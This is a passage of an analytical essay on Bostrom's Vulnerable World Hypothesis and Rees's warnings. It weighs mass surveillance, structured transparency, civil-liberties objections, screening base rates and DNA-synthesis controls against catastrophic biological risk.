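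The outcome therefore depends on how many members of the residual gain the technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would be over 8,000 people today. He offers no survey or crime data for this number. He argues that human character varies so much that, for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose it, and that more would think of it after the first attack. This is good evidence that the fraction is above zero, but it doesn't establish much about its size.

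### Why restraint and better motives are not enough

Bostrom agrees with Rees that a general halt to science is hopeless. It would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere, and a successful halt would leave humanity permanently stagnant, which he regards as an existential catastrophe in itself.

He is more hopeful about selective restraint. Laser enrichment of uranium, for example, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also make bombs easier to build, so he would discourage research on it. He would also hesitate to speed up the development of DNA synthesis machines, and would rather have a few closely monitored companies offer synthesis as a service than let anyone buy a machine. Restraint can help even if, as Rees says, someone, somewhere will eventually do whatever can be done, because a vaccine is much more valuable if it arrives before the corresponding weapon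 than after it. But restraint only delays dangerous technologies, which does not solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

Other measures have similar gaps. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, control of materials fails when the ingredients are already widely available, and deterrence fails against people who will act even if they are certain to be caught.

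Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. To see why, let R be the number of people in the residual who have the technology, and T the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if R is at least T. Nobody knows T before the technology appears, so Bostrom spreads the probability roughly evenly over factors of ten. For example, a new weapon might be about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

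With 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, devastation meant about 1.2 billion deaths. T therefore runs from about 1,200 attackers, if each kills a million, down to one. That is a range of about three factors of ten. Halving R moves it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a factor of ten, so it crosses about a tenth of the range:

0.3 ÷ 3 = 10 percent

If T could lie anywhere within a range of six orders of magnitude, the answer would be 5 percent. Bostrom says only that the range covers "several orders of magnitude", but widths of three to six reproduce his estimate.

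These are percentage points to subtract from the probability of devastation, so they equal a 5 or 10 percent cut in the risk only if R starts near the top of the range, where devastation was almost certain. If 8,000 people have the technology and T is at most 1,200, halving R achieves nothing, because 4,000 attackers are still far too many. If one attacker is enough and the world can expect only one attempt every ten years, halving the number of attempts almost halves the yearly risk. Bostrom's pessimism about motives is therefore justified for a weapon that millions could use, but much less so while only specialists can use it. He partly allows for this, noting that closer screening of laboratory staff could help during the first few years after a dangerous discovery.

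### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

The remaining protection against a Type-1 vulnerability is preventive policing good enough to stop people who cannot be deterred. Bostrom illustrates it with the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and programs and people monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use such a system.

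He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people of 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was about $87 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share 1.2 percent. His claim was correct only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and puts world GDP at roughly $135 trillion and the share at 0.8 percent. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of chips and cameras, which trade internationally, while purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

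By 2026 the claim holds on both measures. At $140 per person, covering 8.3 billion people would cost $1.16 trillion, or about 0.95 percent of world GDP at market rates and 0.55 percent at purchasing-power parity. Part of this improvement is due to inflation, since $140 now buys less equipment than it did in 2019.

Bostrom gives the $140 figure as a condition and does not estimate what the system would actually cost. That budget allows 1.6 cents per person per hour for the whole system. In 2025 Google charged roughly 13 cents for its cheapest Gemini model to process an hour of ordinary video with sound, sampled at one frame per second. At that rate, continuous analysis would cost about $1,100 per person per year, eight times the budget. But few designers would send every hour of footage to such a model. If a small program in the tag discarded the 99 percent that showed people sleeping, eating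 or typing, the larger model would cost only about $11 per person per year. AI analysis has therefore become affordable, provided that the first filter misses very little.

Human labour could cost more. If the system wrongly flagged each person once a week and an officer needed five minutes to check each alarm, the world would need about 20 million full-time officers. With one false alarm per person per year, it would need fewer than 400,000. Better AI should reduce false alarms, but some dangerous work looks the same as harmless work. A biologist filmed moving clear liquid between tubes could be making a vaccine or a weapon. Bostrom acknowledges that feasibility depends on whether the dangerous behaviour can be distinguished from behaviour nobody wants to ban. A bomb made from glass and a battery would be much easier to spot than a modified virus.

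He also expects such a system to save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This seems plausible only if the system works as intended, and the expected saving does not account for the loss of privacy.

### Building the capacity before it is needed

Bostrom argues that governments might get too little warning if they wait for a specific danger to appear before building a surveillance system. A respected laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use the result to kill millions. Governments might then have only days or even hours to act, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore suggests that it may be feasible to develop the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey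 totalitarianism", in which a later ruler could use the system for total control, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might be safer than a hasty one begun in a crisis.

International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom therefore thinks a general defence needs strong global governance as well as preventive policing.

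The timing argument is persuasive about how long a standby system would take to build, but less so about whether it would work when switched on. Its operators would have to recognize preparations for an attack that nobody had foreseen. Modern AI makes this easier than it was in 2019, because operators can describe a new danger to a general-purpose model in words instead of collecting thousands of examples. But an untested system would probably make many errors in its first days, when errors would matter most. Building the system in advance would also be politically difficult, because it is most valuable in the cases where voters would have the least reason to accept it. Bostrom expects strong public support after a few cities have been destroyed, but concedes that without such clear evidence the will to act may never appear.

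Bostrom presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he does not give. He warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government in the wrong hands might end political progress for good. He does not weigh these dangers against the benefits or offer an overall verdict. In practice he would start with narrower steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of biological equipment. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report on his 2019 TED talk, quotes him telling the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It also quotes his concession that mass surveillance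 and global governance have "huge downsides".

### Bostrom and Rees compared

Rees and Bostrom both think that technology could give a few malicious people the power to cause a catastrophe, and that ordinary policing would not stop them. Rees was equally worried about accidents. Bioerror, such as a known virus escaping from a careless laboratory, fits none of Bostrom's types of vulnerability neatly, because Type-1 requires people who want destruction and Type-0 requires a danger hidden even from careful scientists.

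Rees made dated predictions and put odds on them. Bostrom's hypothesis has no date, so a century without disaster would not refute it, because a later invention could still cause one. The death toll in Bostrom's definition is also more than a thousand times the million casualties that Rees's bet required. A disaster on Rees's scale is easier to believe in, but it would justify much less surveillance.

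Rees and Bostrom largely agree on research, and both would speed up protective technologies and hold back some dangerous ones. They differ more about motives. Rees hoped that a fairer society would produce fewer disaffected people, while Bostrom's calculation suggests that even a large reduction in their number might barely matter once a weapon became easy enough to make. Rees asked whether nations should yield more sovereignty to international agencies. Bostrom wants a capacity to compel states in an emergency, and notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could provide it.

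Rees suggested that people might have to accept intrusive surveillance, and later that they probably would. Bostrom specified what such surveillance would have to do, discussed its drawbacks and explained why it might have to be in place before a dangerous technology appears. He went further than Rees on what safety could require, but was just as reluctant to recommend surveillance outright.

The reference list of Bostrom's 2019 paper contains no work by Rees, so any debt to him is undocumented. But Rees had earlier written the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Cirkovic. In it he asked whether society could protect itself against error or terror without sacrificing "its diversity and individualism". He also wondered how the global village would cope with its village idiots when "even one could be too many".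 This is the extreme case of a Type-1 vulnerability, a term Bostrom published eleven years later.

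## Objections from liberty and the replies

Civil libertarians have written little about Rees himself. The strongest arguments against his suggestion come from disputes over American surveillance after September 2001. Some critics in those disputes were answering Posner and a few Bostrom, while others had none of the three in mind.

### A system that outlives its builders

In June 2013 Julian Sanchez, a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized the National Security Agency for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two other libertarians had defended the programme, partly by arguing that critics could not name a single abuse. Sanchez named several by the FBI, but thought past abuse was the wrong test. He imagined a law that put a camera in every home, which officials switched on only with a warrant and used scrupulously for years. The cameras would be hard to remove, and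 a later government could turn them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgement. Salon praised Sanchez's post in a commentary headlined *Turnkey totalitarianism* (2013), the phrase Bostrom later used for this danger.

The history of the phone programme partly supports Sanchez. After the 2001 attacks, Congress let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials then argued that everyone's records were relevant, because some would probably matter to a future case. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write the law, objected that Congress had meant targeted requests. Sanchez (2013), in *Statement of Julian Sanchez*, told a Senate committee that he saw a pattern across several areas of intelligence work, beginning with powers that the public had understood to be limited. But a democracy can take such a system apart. Congress ended the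 bulk collection in 2015, though only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed the programme.

Bostrom quotes Sanchez's warning at length, but hopes that a careful early project would forestall a hasty one. To use invented figures, suppose there is a one-in-five chance this century of a crisis that leads to hasty total surveillance, and that half of such systems end in tyranny. Without an early project, the risk of tyranny from this source is 10 percent. A careful early system lowers the risk only if its own chance of ending in tyranny is below 10 percent, counting all the decades in which someone might misuse it. Nobody has good estimates of either risk. Bostrom adds that even a net increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction, and concedes that other governments might copy the system without its safeguards.

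His other answer is "structured transparency", a design that divides control of the system. Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. In one version, software sends a suspicious video, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation.

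Dividing control works well against a single corrupt official. If five bodies must all agree, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000, provided these events are independent. But a coup or a landslide election could deliver all five at once. If the chance of that is one percent, it is a thousand times the risk the designers calculated. A government could replace the key holders even if cryptography prevented a minister from opening files without the other key holders' consent.

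In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen responded to Bostrom and sketched a system of "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provable" he meant very strong practical guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible. He was surprised that Apple and Google had done so little harm to individuals, given that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of its targets. He also found it encouraging that past surveillance agencies had little outside oversight and no effective competition, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

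Nielsen offers this as a research question, not a design, and he is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's proposal. His example of Apple is less reassuring than it seems, because Apple cannot imprison anyone, courts can punish it, and dissatisfied customers can buy another phone. Nielsen himself observes that surveillance tends naturally towards monopoly, which would make it hard to use competition as a safeguard.

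A different proposal is reciprocal transparency, in which citizens can watch officials as fully as officials watch them. The science fiction writer David Brin argues for it in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, a chapter of a book published five years before Rees's. He describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any street camera, and can also look into police headquarters and the camera control room. Brin thinks it is too late to stop the cameras, so people can choose only who has access to them.

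In *Privacy and Power*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) answered that equal disclosure does not make people equally powerful. A police officer who learns someone's name can search databases, open a record or add the name to a watch list, while a citizen who learns the officer's name gains no comparable power. Schneier therefore favours openness for government and privacy for everyone else. Readers who defended Brin in the comments pointed out that, under his proposal, citizens could also inspect the officer's searches and challenge the record. Exposing abuse this way would help only if courts or voters could still punish it.

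Neither man was discussing engineered diseases, and Brin's reciprocal transparency suits street policing much better than Rees's problem. Homes in Brin's open city remain private, so its cameras would miss a laboratory in a spare bedroom. If the cameras also covered laboratories, any citizen could learn dangerous techniques by watching experts at work. The public could still audit the watchers' decisions without seeing the laboratory footage.

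### Finding one plotter in a million

Even a trustworthy surveillance system might not find the attacker. Posner argued in *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006) that the government could lawfully intercept all electronic communications if computers discarded the innocent ones before anyone read them. The law professor Daniel Solove, in a review on his site TeachPrivacy, questioned whether any program could pick out only the communications about terrorism.

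An example with invented figures shows why it is hard to find plotters by screening a whole population. Suppose that one person in a million is plotting a catastrophic attack, or 8,000 people out of 8 billion. A test catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, which is far better than any known test for violent intentions. It would catch 7,920 plotters but also flag about 8 million innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter, because innocent people so outnumber plotters that even a tiny error rate produces many more false alarms than correct identifications.

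Bostrom thinks that after an easily made weapon had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He offers this as a prediction, not a recommendation. Using the test in the example would mean jailing about 1,000 innocent people per plotter, ten times his figure. To match his ratio, the test could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

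Follow-up checks can improve these numbers enormously. If the authorities gave everyone who was flagged a second test, and then a third, each as accurate as the first and making its errors independently, the results would be:

| Tests failed | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7,920 | 8,000,000 | 80 |
| Two | 7,841 | 8,000 | 159 |
| Three | 7,762 | 8 | 238 |

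False alarms therefore do not make mass surveillance useless, as long as people who are flagged are investigated further rather than immediately imprisoned. If each first-round case took ten hours, 45,000 full-time investigators could investigate all 8 million in a year. But if the system tested everyone daily and made new errors each time, it would need about 16 million investigators.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A vaccine researcher who fails one test because of an interest in viruses is likely to fail the next for the same reason. If one percent of the innocent people flagged in the first round looked suspicious on every test, 80,000 of them would remain no matter how often the authorities repeated the tests. Interviews and laboratory inspections could clear many of them by providing a new kind of evidence. Bostrom also mentions milder measures for people under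 weak suspicion, such as denying them dangerous equipment or requiring his surveillance tags only for people on a watch list.

The missed plotters are a more serious problem for Bostrom's case. Three rounds of testing clear almost all innocent people but miss 238 plotters, and just one with the worst weapons he imagines could devastate civilization. Flagging people more readily would catch more plotters but also raise more false alarms. Surveillance would be more useful against a weapon that takes hundreds of attackers to do that much damage, because stopping most of them would prevent the worst outcome.

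Targeted policing avoids many of these errors by starting from a lead. Defenders of the NSA programme credited it with stopping Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Sanchez replied that, on the public record, investigators found Zazi because he wrote to an al-Qaeda email account they were already watching. The case counts against bulk collection, but a lead of this kind is unlikely to expose Rees's loner, who has no accomplices to contact.

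### Weighing rights in an emergency

Posner thought the balance between civil liberties and security should shift with the danger, but his libertarian critics distrust the people who would set it. The Mises Daily reviewer of *Catastrophe* argued that Posner had overlooked the greatest threat to human life, the state, and cited an estimate that governments killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. The reviewer also noted that Posner was willing to consider collective punishment, such as punishing terrorists' families. Posner pointed out that economic sanctions on Iraq had already harmed innocent people in a similar way.

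The estimate comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, and many historians think his totals are too high. If it is right, governments killed an average of 1.7 million of their own people a year. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold would kill about 1.2 billion people, so a yearly probability of one in 700 would produce the same average toll. This is a good reason to count tyranny among the catastrophes, but judging which danger is greater would require a probability for the attack. The reviewer thought that few terrorists would want to release a plague in the United States if the country stopped intervening abroad. This may be true of some organized groups, but Aum Shinrikyo attacked its own country, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was an American government scientist.

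Solove's criticism is narrower, because he accepts that constitutional rights change and that judges have to balance them. He objects to Posner's advice that judges who are unsure of the consequences should generally defer to the other branches of government. Solove sees no reason to think the executive is better at weighing liberty against security, and suspects it gives security too much weight. He adds that Posner largely assumes the danger is grave and examines the harm of surveillance much less closely.

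He also corrects how Posner compares liberty with security. The American constitution rarely forbids surveillance outright, but it usually requires the government to justify a search to a judge. Only the security lost through that requirement should therefore be weighed against liberty. If a programme would stop ten attacks without warrants and nine with them (invented figures), the loss to weigh is one attack, not ten. This useful correction also applies to Rees and Bostrom, since a large loss of privacy might bring only a small improvement over supervised surveillance.

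David Cole, a law professor who reviewed the same book for The New York Review of Books, questioned who may strike the balance. Congress had made it a crime for officials to carry out certain wiretaps without a warrant, but the administration did so anyway, and Posner saw nothing wrong with this. If the executive can reset the balance whenever it sees an emergency, limits that legislators set in calmer times will fail just when people need them.

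Posner (2001), in *Security Versus Civil Liberties*, had already answered such critics a few months after the September 11 attacks. He claimed that American officials had underestimated dangers more often than they had exaggerated them, citing Pearl Harbor, Soviet espionage, the missiles in Cuba and the September 11 attacks. He argued that overreactions become clear only in hindsight. He applied this even to the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War, asking whether anyone knew at the time that it was unnecessary. He did not think security should always take priority over liberty, and wrote that Lincoln would have been wrong to cancel the election of 1864.

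Posner's list of dangers that officials underestimated is a biased sample, because such dangers may end in famous disasters, while dangers that officials exaggerate often leave little trace beyond the people they mistreated. Pearl Harbor was also mainly a failure to anticipate an attack by a foreign navy, which closer surveillance of Americans would not have corrected.

The internment is a poor example for Posner too. In January 1942 Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, reported that most Japanese Americans were loyal and that the authorities should judge suspects individually. Government lawyers did not tell the Supreme Court about his report when the Court reviewed the wartime restrictions. Some officials knew better at the time, but the courts deferred to others. A FindLaw commentator who was otherwise fairly sympathetic to Posner's flexible view attributed the episode to exaggerated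 military fears, racism and timid judges.

In the same article Posner called the war on drugs "a big flop". He explained that drug buyers rarely complain to the police, so officers rely on informers, wiretaps and random searches. Likewise, no one complains about a person preparing a pathogen alone until it is too late. If decades of intrusive policing could not suppress a crime that millions commit, that is some reason to doubt that such policing would stop every member of a tiny group.

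Posner is right that any plausible rule must account for the size of the danger. If a particular weapon really could kill a billion people, few of his critics would want judges to treat the threat like burglary. But his opponents are more convincing on procedure. The record supports requiring evidence from outside the executive and setting expiry dates for emergency powers.

### Less intrusive means

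Another objection is that governments should first try measures that restrict liberty less. In 2004 the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote a column in Wired about "insanely destructive devices", his term for self-replicating pathogens or machines that individuals might one day build. *Lessig on IDDs*, a blog post summarizing the column, describes how he had asked a class to find policies against them. Most of the students wanted to lock down scientific thought, which Lessig called "positively soviet". One suggested removing the incentives to make such weapons. Lessig preferred that approach, which resembles Rees's hope for a society with fewer disaffected people.

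Bostrom's doubts about changing motives also apply to this approach and are strongest for a weapon that almost anyone could make. He sees more value in an indirect effect, since a slightly kinder population might cooperate better and support stronger institutions.

Some critics of Bostrom argue that free and rapid invention is a defence. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could make an engineered virus less dangerous. If every harmful technology has an antidote, they say, the world should discover both as quickly as possible. They also fear that a global surveillance state would seek out weapons to protect its own power and suppress inventions that might threaten it.

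The fear about the state is reasonable, but the argument from antidotes depends on their arriving in time. Suppose that ten dangerous inventions each have one antidote, and that within each pair either is equally likely to come first. The chance that all ten antidotes come first is one in 1,024. If any came late, survival would depend on how quickly people could make and distribute them. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker needs to use a weapon only once. Faster science brings both weapons and antidotes sooner, so Bostrom's preference for speeding up protective technologies in particular seems better.

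Controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers could provide more immediate protection. Bostrom would require background checks for laboratory staff, monitor some experiments, protect whistleblowers and license amateur genetic engineering. He would also require companies that make DNA to order to verify their customers. Many of these companies already compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms before shipping it.

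Such controls do not necessarily make suspicion more accurate. If a country applied the test from the earlier example to 100,000 laboratory workers, and plotters were no more common among them than elsewhere, a flagged worker would still be about a thousand times more likely to be innocent than guilty. But the test would wrongly flag only about 100 people, all of whom had accepted supervision as a condition of their work, and everyone else would keep their privacy.

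Existing controls have serious gaps. American rules require security checks for people with access to the most dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that a malicious scientist can look for a country with laxer rules. He adds that the rules focus on physical samples, although information and techniques increasingly matter more. In a test approved by the FBI and reported in 2024, Rey Edison and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

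Stricter rules and better software could close many of these gaps with far less loss of privacy than watching everyone. Bostrom replies that targeted controls cover only some of the possible dangers, perhaps only for a time. They would do nothing against a weapon made from household materials, and would become less effective if people could make long stretches of DNA at home. He is right about those cases, but neither exists yet. As long as a biological attack requires specialist skills and materials from a supplier, governments can watch the laboratories and suppliers without watching everyone else.
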